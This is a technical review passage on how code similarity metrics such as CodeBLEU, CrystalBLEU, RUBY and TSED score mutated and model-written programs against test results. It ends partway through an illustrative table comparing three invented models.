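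A program can still score high when the data-flow match detects its mistake. In `count_below`, returning `x` breaks one of twelve data-flow relations, which lowers CodeBLEU by 0.25/12, or 0.021, with equal weights and by 0.033 with the recommended weights. Longer programs have more relations, so this penalty also shrinks with length. The data-flow match detects the wrong variable but not the wrong operator, yet the version that returns `x` scores 0.961, higher than the version with `<=`. This is because the wrong variable is the last token of the program and therefore breaks fewer n-grams.

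### CrystalBLEU, RUBY and TSED

Several metrics try to improve on BLEU or CodeBLEU but still compare the candidate with a reference. Unrelated programs in the same language share many n-grams, such as `) {` in Java, because the language requires them. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) tries to correct for this. Its code counts all n-grams of one to four tokens in a large body of programs and ignores the 500 most frequent when it computes BLEU. The number is adjustable. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write driving scenarios, gives the recommended range as 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++, while *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) used 50.

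Ignoring common n-grams helps separate similar programs from unrelated ones, as tests by Eghbali and Pradel show, but it can either reduce or increase the penalty for a wrong operator. Suppose the list of frequent n-grams contains every 1-gram in `count_below` except the names `count_below`, `xs` and `limit`. The `<=` then drops out of the 1-gram count, 1-gram precision rises to 5/5, and the total score rises from 0.903 to 0.911. If the list also contains ten of the matching n-grams at each longer order, mismatches make up a larger share of what remains, and the score falls to 0.85. Which of these happens depends on how common the surrounding code is. If `<=` and `>` received different scores, it would be because one is more frequent in other people's programs.

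RUBY, which Tran and colleagues designed for programs translated from one language to another, compares program dependence graphs, a more informative representation, when it can. Each vertex in the graph is a statement or condition, and an edge joins two vertices when one uses a value computed at the other or when a condition at one decides whether the other runs. RUBY approximates the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits that would turn one graph into the other, because the exact distance generally takes too long to compute. If the code is too broken to produce a graph, RUBY compares syntax trees, and if there is no usable tree either, it compares tokens. Tran and colleagues chose this order because the graph comparison agreed best with a developer's ratings.

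```
graph similarity = 1 − (graph edits) / (size of graph 1 + size of graph 2)
tree similarity  = 1 − (tree edits) / (nodes in tree 1 + nodes in tree 2)
text similarity  = 1 − (token edits) / (tokens in the longer program)
```

The size of a graph is its number of vertices plus its number of edges, which is roughly 18 for a dependence graph of `count_below`. Changing `<` to `<=` leaves every edge in place and alters at most one vertex, so the graph similarity is about 1 − 1/36 = 0.97, or 1 if the vertex labels omit the operator. Comparing tokens would give a lower similarity of 1 − 2/28 = 0.93, because replacing the operator takes one deletion and one insertion.

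The order of the three levels therefore favours programs with logic errors. A program with one still parses, so it is likely to qualify for the graph comparison, where it looks most like the reference. Badly broken programs get their scores from the other two levels. Of 375 methods translated by one system, only 75 qualified for the graph comparison and 123 for the tree comparison. For another system the numbers were 239 and 292. The RUBY scores of two candidates may come from different formulas, so the scores are hard to compare.

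TSED, short for Tree Similarity of Edit Distance, compares only syntax trees. Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, extended it from database queries to general programming languages. It parses both programs with tree-sitter and finds the cheapest series of deletions, insertions and renamings that turns one tree into the other:

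```
TSED = max( 1 − (cost of the edits) / (nodes in the larger tree), 0 )
```

This penalizes small structural changes less than CodeBLEU's AST match, where one altered construct also stops every construct around it from matching. Song and colleagues found that a weight of 0.8 for insertions and 1 for the other edits worked best on Java. They judged this by agreement with GPT-4's ratings of the programs' structural similarity, not by whether the programs worked.

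The full tree for `count_below` has 43 nodes, of which 28 are tokens and 15 are larger constructs. Changing one operator renames a single node, so TSED is 1 − 1/43 = 0.977. An implementation that leaves out anonymous nodes would give 1. *Code Roulette* (2025), which used TSED to measure how much generated code changes when the prompt changes, points out that TSED measures differences in syntax and that programs with similar structures may behave differently.

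### The amount of difference and the kind of difference

CrystalBLEU, RUBY, TSED and CodeBLEU's four components all compute a score by counting the n-grams, subtrees, relations or edits in which two programs differ and dividing by a measure of size. But differences of the same size can have different effects on what a program does. In `count_below`, replacing `<` with `!=` gives wrong results. In a loop where `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one until it reaches the size of a list, `while i < size` and `while i != size` do the same thing. If the programs are equally long, a formula that counts mismatches lowers the score by the same amount for both changes.

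For some purposes, such as plagiarism detection, a pair of programs that differ by one operator should get a high score, because a student who copies a program and changes one operator has still copied it. Ebrahim and Joy tested code metrics as plagiarism detectors on pairs of student and contest programs. Without any clean-up of the code, CrystalBLEU, CodeBLEU and RUBY were each better than JPlag, a plagiarism detection tool, at ranking copied pairs above independent ones.

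Giving operators more weight would not solve the problem for generated code, because it would also increase the penalty for correct code such as the version with `limit > x`. The right penalty for a changed operator ranges from zero to the whole score, depending on the rest of the program and its inputs. Setting it correctly would require determining whether the two programs compute the same thing, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can do that for every pair of programs.

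## Experiments with deliberately altered programs

To test a metric on thousands of pairs of programs, researchers generate mutants, which are copies of working programs with small errors added, and score them against the originals. Many also rewrite programs to look different but behave the same. A metric that measures what programs do should score the rewritten programs high and the mutants low.

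Dristi and Dwyer ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They built LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs, and used it to test CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and two metrics that rely on language models, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore. CodeBERTScore compares the vectors that a model computes for each token, and CodeScore is a model trained to predict the share of tests a program passes.

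### The LoCaL benchmark

Dristi and Dwyer started from correct solutions in four existing collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain single functions, while APPS and PIE contain whole programs. They used all 164 HumanEval solutions and the 100 longest from each of the other three, since longer programs have more places to make a change.

Dristi and Dwyer created the mutants with MutPy, a mutation testing tool for Python. Mutation testing normally measures the quality of a test suite by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. Dristi and Dwyer modified MutPy to save every faulty copy. The faults it plants include deleting an arithmetic operator and making a loop run zero times.

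GPT-4 was asked to write the equivalent programs by making each reference faster, for example with a better algorithm or by storing results for reuse. The PIE dataset already pairs slow programs with faster ones, so its programs needed no rewriting.

They then used differential fuzzing to measure how often the two programs in each pair agree. This method generates large numbers of test inputs, runs both programs on them and compares the outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answers. Each pair of functions ran on 2,000 inputs and each pair of whole programs on 1,000. Dristi and Dwyer left out runs that timed out, repeated the process five times and averaged the results.

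Random inputs are often meaningless. For example, one MBPP function expects a sorted list and the length of that list, so a random list and a random number would test it poorly. Dristi and Dwyer therefore had GPT-4 write rules for valid inputs to each task, and they checked the rules by hand.

| Variant | Pairs | Average surface similarity | Average functional similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
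| Mutants | 2,652 | 0.922 | 0.093 |
| Optimized programs | 465 | 0.644 | 0.985 |

The average mutant agrees with its original on only about one input in eleven, so most of these programs fail on most inputs. A subtle error can leave functional similarity much higher. For example, the version of `count_below` from the previous section that uses `<=` instead of `<` gives a wrong count only when the list contains the limit. With lists of ten random whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a random limit from the same range, this happens about 1% of the time. The program's functional similarity would therefore be about 0.99, and its CodeBLEU of 0.952 would count as slightly too low. LoCaL's results therefore mainly concern faults that change the output on many inputs.

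### Scores for equivalent programs

PIE supplied 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing. Every pair should score 1, so an ideal metric's scores would not correlate with surface similarity. The Spearman correlation with surface similarity was 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore.

A high figure for CodeBLEU was almost inevitable, because CodeBLEU and surface similarity both compare text and syntax trees. The CodeBERTScore result is more informative, because its designers wanted it to recognise equivalent programs that are worded differently.

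CrystalBLEU's correlation is lower partly because the metric drops the 50 most frequent n-grams. This left some pairs with almost nothing in common, so they scored 0. Dristi and Dwyer think the correlation would otherwise have been higher. They also found that CodeScore's scores varied widely on unfamiliar programs, which suggests that something besides the code's appearance affects the scores.

### Distinguishability

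Distinguishability is a metric's average score on equivalent pairs divided by its average score on non-equivalent pairs. A value above 1 means that equivalent pairs score higher on average. Eghbali and Pradel introduced the measure in *CrystalBLEU* and reported that their metric separates similar programs from unrelated ones better than BLEU and CodeBLEU do. They made their non-equivalent pairs from solutions to different problems.

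Dristi and Dwyer repeated this test with 100 equivalent and 100 unrelated pairs of Python programs from PIE. They then replaced the unrelated pairs with 100 mutants, each paired with its original, choosing only mutants whose functional similarity was 0. The table gives averages over ten random samples.

| Metric | Score, equivalent | Score, unrelated | Score, mutants | Distinguishability, unrelated | Distinguishability, mutants |
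| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

When the comparison includes mutants, all four metrics score the wrong programs higher than the correct ones. CodeBLEU averages 0.97 for programs that fail on every input and 0.49 for programs that behave the same as the reference.

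CrystalBLEU had the highest distinguishability in the original test and has the lowest in the new one, a fall of 95%. The original test suited it well because solutions to different problems share little except common Python syntax, such as `def`, `for` and `in`. CrystalBLEU ignores the most common n-grams, so its average for unrelated pairs drops to 0.05. A mutant shares nearly all of its original's n-grams, including rare ones, so ignoring the common ones makes no difference. Dristi and Dwyer call the original design seriously flawed, which seems a little harsh, since Eghbali and Pradel's claim was about unrelated programs and the new data support it. But the original test did not measure whether CrystalBLEU can detect a fault in a program written for the right task.

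Similarity metrics can also miss faults larger than a wrong operator. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives a Java example in which the reference returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate only reports whether the item is there. Another returns the position correctly but uses a different kind of loop. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both give the wrong candidate a higher score.

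The size of a distinguishability value can mislead, because the ratio depends heavily on how close the smaller average is to zero. On unrelated pairs, CrystalBLEU's ratio is almost three times CodeBLEU's, but the gap between the two averages is about the same (0.34 for CrystalBLEU and 0.32 for CodeBLEU). Subtracting 0.7 from every CodeBERTScore would raise its distinguishability from 1.25 to about 19 without changing the order of any two programs. This may be why Zhou and colleagues reported that CodeBERTScore has higher distinguishability than other metrics, while Dristi and Dwyer found it had the lowest on unrelated pairs. Such a shift doesn't change whether the value is above or below 1, and with mutants it is below 1 for all four metrics.

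### Errors on the whole benchmark

Dristi and Dwyer also calculated each metric's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and a pair's functional similarity. For comparison, they did the same with 854 pairs from CodeScore's test data, after measuring their functional similarity by fuzzing.

| Metric | CodeScore's test data | LoCaL, mutants | LoCaL, optimized | LoCaL, all pairs |
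| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

All four metrics did worse on LoCaL than giving every pair a score of 0.5, which would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

The differences between the metrics mostly reflect how high their scores tend to be. CodeBERTScore gives LoCaL pairs an average of 0.91 regardless of what the programs do, which happens to be nearly right for the optimized programs. Its error on mutants is about what it would be if every mutant got the maximum score. CrystalBLEU has the lowest error on mutants and the highest on optimized programs, as expected of a metric that often gives low scores.

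The overall figures depend on the mix of pairs, and Dristi and Dwyer chose the pairs to be hard. Mutants make up 85% of LoCaL only because MutPy can produce many mutants of a program, while GPT-4 often found just one way to speed it up. CodeBLEU's overall error of 0.80 is therefore not an estimate of its error in ordinary use.

CodeScore's test data have the opposite bias. None of those 854 pairs have both a surface similarity of at least 0.90 and a functional similarity of at most 0.10, whereas 60% of LoCaL's mutants do. Dristi and Dwyer chose these cut-offs to maximise the difference in the metrics' errors, so the exact percentage matters less than the absence of such pairs from CodeScore's data. Most pairs in CodeScore's data both look and behave differently, so a metric that measures only appearance gets them right.

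All four metrics did worst on programs from APPS, followed by PIE. Both collections contain whole programs, so this is consistent with the formulas, where one wrong token lowers the score less in a longer program.

### Harmful and harmless changes of similar size

LoCaL's mutants are tiny edits, while its optimized programs are often substantial rewrites, so a metric that counts differences will score the mutants higher. A fairer comparison would use small changes of both kinds.

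Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, made a dataset of program pairs by altering functions from MBPP. Their harmless changes include renaming a variable, inserting code that never runs, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and writing `a > b` as `b < a`. Their harmful changes swap an operator, such as `+` for `-` or `and` for `or`, or exchange `True` and `False`. They did not check that the altered programs still compiled. The test set has 1,860 equivalent pairs and 2,555 non-equivalent ones.

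They judged each metric by its average precision. To calculate it, they ranked all pairs by score. For each equivalent pair, they found the percentage of pairs ranked at least as high that were equivalent, then averaged these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 42%. CodeBLEU reached 50.7%, BLEU 48.5%, CrystalBLEU 48.4%, CodeBERTScore 47.5% and CodeScore 46.5%.

The metrics' small margin over chance seems to come from easy cases, the pairs of unrelated programs. These make up 1,705 of the 2,555 non-equivalent pairs, and the other 850 are mutants. A metric that ranked every unrelated pair last but every mutant above every equivalent program would have an average precision of 47.0%, and all five metrics are within four points of that. Other rankings could give the same figure, but Maveli and colleagues also found that the metrics often scored mutants above 0.9,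 and often higher than the equivalent programs.

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, checked their altered programs more carefully. They made 561 pairs by changing APPS solutions harmlessly and another 561 by swapping operators, then reran the tests to confirm that each change had the intended effect. They list CodeBLEU among their metrics, but their table of results for code omits it. They also tested CodeBERT, the language model from which CodeBERTScore developed, by measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors it produced for each pair. Similarity to the original averaged 0.999 for the broken programs and 0.998 for the harmlessly changed ones. Even solutions to different problems scored 0.966.

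Nikiema and colleagues recommend replacing cosine similarity with a score based on the straight-line distance between the vectors, which they say improves the results by 24 to 66%. The change lowers the scores of both the broken programs, to 0.758, and the intact ones, to 0.688. The broken programs still score higher, by a wider margin than with cosine similarity.

However, when they compared syntax trees by edit distance, the scores were 1.00 for the intact programs and 0.22 for the broken ones, which would be an excellent separation. It is hard to see how an edit distance could produce these scores, because swapping one operator should leave the score close to 1 and inserting unused code should lower it, as with TSED.

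### High scores as evidence of equivalence

Some researchers have used parts of CodeBLEU to check that a change to code is harmless. *ReCode* (2022) tests how well code models perform on rewritten prompts, including prompts whose code has been changed. To show that its rewrites preserve meaning, it reports that 77% of them have a CodeBLEU AST match above 0.9 and 89% have a data-flow match above 0.9. But replacing `<` with `>` leaves both at 1, so high values cannot rule out a logic error. *ReCode* also notes that inserting unused code and switching between loop types lower the scores, although neither changes what the program does, so low values do not reliably indicate an error either.

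High scores are better evidence of copying than of correct function. ConPlag, one of the datasets in Ebrahim and Joy's plagiarism study, consists of accepted solutions to programming contests. The copied and independent programs all passed the contest's tests, so even a perfect measure of function could not distinguish them. CrystalBLEU distinguished them well. After Ebrahim and Joy removed comments, import statements and extra spaces, it ranked copied pairs better overall than Dolos, the stronger of the two dedicated plagiarism tools in the study.

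They also graded the copied programs by how thoroughly the copier had disguised them. The copier changes only comments and layout at the lightest of the six levels, reorganises functions at the fourth, and replaces loops and conditions with equivalent ones at the fifth and sixth. All the methods performed worse from the fourth level on. They would therefore miss copies when used to detect plagiarism, and give low scores to correct programs when used to grade generated code.

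### Faults planted in a model's own programs

In the experiments so far, the candidate is an altered copy of the reference, but real candidates are rarely that similar to it. For a more realistic test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CodeScore-R*, had ChatGPT write Java solutions to HumanEval's problems and compared them with the human-written references. Of these solutions, 68% passed their tests. They then planted operator faults in a growing share of the passing programs and counted those programs as failures. Beforehand, they replaced all names in both the solutions and the references with placeholders so that naming would not affect the scores. The table shows each metric's mean absolute error, where the right score is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails.

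| Share of passing programs mutated | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | CodeBERTScore | CodeScore-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.317 |
| 25% | 0.473 | 0.461 | 0.515 | 0.326 |
| 50% | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.660 | 0.304 |
| 75% | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.788 | 0.320 |
| 100% | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.872 | 0.335 |

In the last row every program counts as wrong, so the error is the average score. CodeBLEU's average is 0.54, far below the 0.97 it gave to mutants in Dristi and Dwyer's test. A faulty program gets a nearly perfect score only if it was already nearly identical to the reference.

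The first and last rows also allow a rough estimate of how CodeBLEU scores ChatGPT's own failures. If a planted fault barely changes the score, as the formulas imply, then the passing programs averaged about 0.60 both before and after mutation, and the programs that ChatGPT itself got wrong averaged about 0.42. CodeBLEU scores would then be of some use for identifying ChatGPT's own failures but almost none for identifying planted faults.

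A mutation experiment can show that a metric fails and why, but not how often it fails in practice. Mutation testing rests on the assumption that planted faults represent real ones well, as *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) explains. Maveli and colleagues defend their simple changes by arguing that typing errors and careless copying cause similar faults in real code. That argument is reasonable for people but less so for language models, because many of the models' failures on contest problems seem to come from bad plans. Dristi and Dwyer's results are also limited to Python, as are those of Maveli and colleagues.

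Yang and colleagues also tested a change that doesn't affect what the programs do. They replaced the names in ChatGPT's Java-to-Python translations with placeholders but left the references unchanged. CodeBLEU's error rose from 0.352 to 0.549, and BLEU's rose from 0.347 to 0.718.

### Training metrics on mutants

A metric based on a language model can learn from examples, so training it on mutants might fix the problem. Dristi and Dwyer tried this with CodeScore. They started with 2,026 training pairs, replaced a growing share of them with LoCaL pairs, and trained five models for each share. They tested the models on 259 pairs from LoCaL's PIE programs, which they had kept out of the training data, and 259 pairs from CodeScore's original test data.

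| LoCaL pairs in training data | Error, held-out LoCaL pairs | Error, original test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The error on held-out LoCaL pairs fell by about 85%, and more than half of that improvement came from the first 10% of LoCaL pairs. Dristi and Dwyer call the study exploratory, and it is small. The published version of CodeScore has an error of only 0.08 on its own kind of data, while these reduced versions start at 0.44, so they had little accuracy to lose on that data.

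A shortcut could also explain the result. In LoCaL, programs that closely resemble their reference are usually wrong, and programs that look quite different are usually right. A model could get a low error by learning this pattern, without learning anything about what programs do. It would then reject a correct program that differs from its reference only in a variable name. Testing the retrained models on small changes that don't affect behavior would show whether they rely on this shortcut.

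Yang and colleagues' metric, CodeScore-R, is less open to this objection because they trained its language model to place a program close to equivalent versions with small changes and far from copies with a changed operator. The metric scores each candidate 1 or 0. It had the lowest error of the eleven metrics they compared, and planting faults hardly affected it, although that test used the same mutation rules as the training.

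CodeScore-R is much worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes. Before any mutation, its error was 0.317 on the Java programs, 68.3% of which were correct, and 0.287 on the Python programs, 71.3% of which were correct. A metric that labelled every program correct would have had the same errors. On translated programs, CodeScore-R did slightly better than such a metric, with errors of 0.175 and 0.125 compared with 0.195 and 0.135. Different combinations of wrong acceptances and rejections could produce these figures, but they are what one would expect if CodeScore-R rejected nearly all the planted faults and accepted nearly all of ChatGPT's own.

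## Comparing scores with test results on model-written code

Correlations between similarity scores and test results range from slightly below zero to above 0.9 for programs that language models wrote. Much of that spread depends on whether the researchers compared single solutions, or averages over tasks or whole models.

### Early findings from 2020 and 2021

Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) made one of the first comparisons in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*. They trained TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python, and tested it on functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes the same solutions in several languages. Besides BLEU and exact match, they measured "computational accuracy", the share of translations that return the same output as the reference for every test input.

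| Direction | Identical to reference | BLEU | Computational accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

Exact match was clearly too strict, since most working translations differed from the reference. Lachaux and colleagues also wrote that BLEU does not correlate well with computational accuracy, but in their own results the two measures rank the six translation directions in the same order, with a Pearson correlation of 0.98. Their complaint that BLEU is "relatively flat" is better supported. Among the four lowest directions, BLEU varies by less than six points, while accuracy ranges from 24.7% to 44.5%. The six averages also can't show whether BLEU separates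 working translations from broken ones in the same direction.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, found that higher BLEU scores went with worse test results on APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems at three levels of difficulty. They compared each generated program with every human solution to its problem and kept the highest BLEU score, which should help correct programs that use a less common method.

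| Level | Solved, GPT-2 (0.1B) | BLEU, GPT-2 | Solved, GPT-Neo (2.7B) | BLEU, GPT-Neo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory | 1.00% | 26.8 | 3.90% | 27.1 |
| Interview | 0.33% | 29.7 | 0.57% | 29.1 |
| Competition | 0.00% | 30.2 | 0.00% | 29.3 |

BLEU rises as the problems get harder, although both models solve fewer of them. Over the whole test set, GPT-Neo averages about half a point less than GPT-2, which is a fraction of its size and solves about a third as many problems. The table shows that BLEU can be just as high for a weaker model. But neither model solved much more than 1% of the problems overall, so nearly all of these scores are for wrong programs, and the table provides little evidence of how BLEU would score a right and a wrong answer to the same problem.

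Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, wrote 80 programs per task. For each task, they plotted the programs' average BLEU against the share that solved it and found little correlation. They attributed this to equivalent programs being worded differently. A task's average BLEU also depends on how many natural ways there are to write a solution, regardless of how often the model gets it right. Over 63% of the model's failures were logic errors, in which the program ran but failed the test assertions.

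*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) contains the most direct early comparison. It introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems with tests. Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU for many Codex solutions to each problem, then compared the scores of correct and incorrect solutions. The scores overlapped considerably, and wrong solutions often scored higher than right ones to the same problem. They concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean more working programs. They published the distributions for only four randomly chosen problems and gave no correlation coefficient, so estimates of the size of the effect have to come from later work.

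### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same task

In the CodeBERTScore paper, Zhou and colleagues measured how well scores from CodeBLEU and several rival metrics correlate with test results. They took programs that a later version of Codex had written for HumanEval in four languages, and labelled each one 1 if it passed all its tests and 0 if it did not. For Kendall's coefficient, they compared only programs written for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't inflate it.

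| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 | 0.046 | 0.391 | 0.118 |
| chrF | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

When programs are labelled only as correct or incorrect, the formula Zhou and colleagues give for these coefficients counts only pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. A coefficient of 0.366 therefore means that CodeBLEU scored the correct program higher in 68% of Python pairs. The figure is 75% for Java, 63% for JavaScript and 59% for C++. Random choice would give 50%.

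CodeBLEU gains very little here from comparing syntax trees and data flow. It beats plain BLEU slightly in three languages and loses to it in Python. On Spearman's coefficient, which Zhou and colleagues also report, it trails BLEU in all four languages, scoring 0.20 to BLEU's 0.30 in C++. METEOR and chrF, which were made to score translations between human languages, beat CodeBLEU in every column. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference a candidate covers, and chrF matches runs of characters instead of tokens. CodeBERTScore only roughly matches METEOR, even though Zhou and colleagues tuned a few of its settings on part of this data.

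CodeBLEU did worse than chance with mutants, but Codex's wrong programs seem to differ more from the reference than its correct ones do, and the metric can detect that difference. The previous section's estimate for ChatGPT's failures is consistent with this pattern. However, Zhou and colleagues' data count programs that don't compile as failures, along with programs that have a wrong operator, so CodeBLEU's success rate on logic errors alone could be lower than these percentages.

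Newer data show a weaker correlation. *MATCH* (2025) reports results on MBPP-Eval, a dataset with about 24 candidates per task from various models and around 100 automatically constructed tests for each task. Programs are scored by the share of tests they pass, so a nearly correct program gets partial credit. CodeBLEU's Kendall coefficient was 0.150, its Spearman coefficient 0.213 and its Pearson coefficient 0.189. Ignoring ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.150 means that CodeBLEU ranks 42.5% of program pairs in the opposite order from the tests. The lower figure may be due to the mix of models, the partial credit or the different tasks, so it doesn't prove that CodeBLEU is less accurate on newer code.

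Concurrent programs are a harder case. They run several threads at once, and a mistake may matter only when the threads take turns in a particular order. Leaving out one keyword, such as `synchronized` in Java, can cause such an error. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, write Java programs for 115 concurrency problems. They judged the programs with a model checker, a tool that goes through the possible orders of execution up to a set limit.

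Most of the models' CodeBLEU scores lay between 0.45 and 0.58, and even models that solved very few problems scored 0.47 to 0.50. The median score for correct programs was 0.536, and many incorrect programs scored in the same range. In this study, a program counts as correct if it compiles and the tool reports no error, such as a deadlock, a crash or the use of only one thread. A program that passes these checks but solves the wrong problem would also count as correct, so some of the overlap may come from mislabeled programs.

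### A test where nearly all failures are logic errors

A very different experiment comes close to isolating logic errors in a model's own output. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's LLM Compiler on "lifting", translating low-level machine instructions into a higher-level form. They used Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, to generate 1,024 random C programs. Each program calculates a checksum, a single number derived from its intermediate values, so a mistake almost anywhere should change the result.

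Näumann and colleagues compiled every program twice, once without optimization (O0) and once with heavy optimization (O3), which rearranges the code to run faster. LLM Compiler then translated the resulting assembly, a readable form of machine instructions, into the LLVM compiler's intermediate language. The researchers compiled this translation back into assembly and ran it. The translation passed if the checksum matched the original.

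They also measured similarity on the assembly code by comparing the recompiled version with the original, so only translations that compiled could get a score.

| Setting | Metric | Mean, passing | Mean, failing | Correlation with passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O0 (338 passed, 228 failed) | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| O3 (643 passed, 276 failed) | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
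| | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Almost all of the failing programs ran to the end and printed a wrong checksum. The published breakdown of failures doesn't add up, but it does exactly if the O0 and O3 figures are swapped in the rows for compilation errors and checksum errors. On that reading, 202 of the 228 failures at O0 and 264 of the 276 at O3 were wrong checksums, and the rest were crashes or endless loops. The wrong checksums are logic errors in the sense used here, and the model made them itself.

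At O0, CodeBLEU could not distinguish failing programs from passing ones. At O3, its scores had a modest correlation of 0.35 with test results. If the scores of passing and failing programs both follow bell curves of the same width, a passing program outscores a failing one about 72% of the time at O3, compared with 47% at O0. Näumann and colleagues conclude that BLEU scores are unrelated to whether programs are equivalent, which is fair for O0 but too strong for CodeBLEU at O3.

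A wrong translation can keep a high score. For example, a decompiler may mistake `lea`, which computes a memory address, for an instruction that loads the value stored at that address.

This test compares assembly, which could help or hurt the metrics. Recompiling removes most of the differences in variable names and layout that ordinarily lower the scores of correct programs. But a compiler may turn two equivalent programs into quite different instructions. CodeBLEU was designed for languages such as Java and C#, so its tree and data-flow scores may measure something different in assembly. Random programs are also unlike the code people ask models to write. The result is therefore better evidence about logic errors than about everyday code generation.

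### Comparing whole models

The best evidence in CodeBLEU's favour comes from comparing models instead of individual programs. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested six models on a large set of contest problems. They calculated CodeBLEU for each solution against up to 250 references, using the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend, and kept the highest score. They found the scores "broadly aligned with functional correctness at the model level". The table shows two of the four languages for which they calculated CodeBLEU.

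| Model | Tests passed, Python | CodeBLEU, Python | Tests passed, Java | CodeBLEU, Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 0.58 | 69% | 0.61 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 57% | 0.57 | 59% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 0.46 | 43% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 0.49 | 41% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 0.49 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 0.43 | 36% | 0.56 |

The correlation across the six models is 0.90 in Python, 0.91 in Java, 0.94 in C and 0.95 in C++. A researcher without tests could have used CodeBLEU to tell the two strongest models from the other four in every language.

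GPT-4.1-mini passed between 9 and 13 percentage points more of the tests than Gemini-2.0-flash, depending on the language, but their CodeBLEU scores never differed by more than 0.01. In Java, Gemini had the higher CodeBLEU score.

CodeBLEU scores can't be reliably compared across languages. The models passed slightly more tests in Python than in any other language, yet Python had the lowest CodeBLEU scores. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the low scores to Python's flexible syntax, which allows many ways of writing the same thing. They also point out that C++ had more references, which raises the chance of a close match. Pooling all 24 combinations of model and language lowers the correlation between CodeBLEU scores and test results from above 0.9 to 0.49.

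CodeBLEU also fell as the problems became harder, from an average of about 0.67 at the easiest of four levels to 0.33 at the hardest, while the models solved fewer problems. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite for BLEU on APPS. The score and the success rate fell together in *PROBE* partly because Nogueira and colleagues assigned the levels by the length and complexity of the reference solutions. Two programmers are less likely to write the same long program than the same short one, even if both get it right. If a study pools programs from easy and hard tasks, this effect alone can produce a correlation between score and correctness.

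### Why averages correlate better than single scores

A metric can rank models perfectly while being almost useless for single programs. In an invented example, three models each write 100 programs. Each model's programs get one of two scores, and half of its correct programs and half of its incorrect ones get the higher score.

| Model | Possible scores | Average score | Correct programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
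| A | 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.50 | 30 |
| B | 0.40 or 0.70 | 0.55 | 50 |
| C | 0.45 or 0.75 | 0.60 | 70 |

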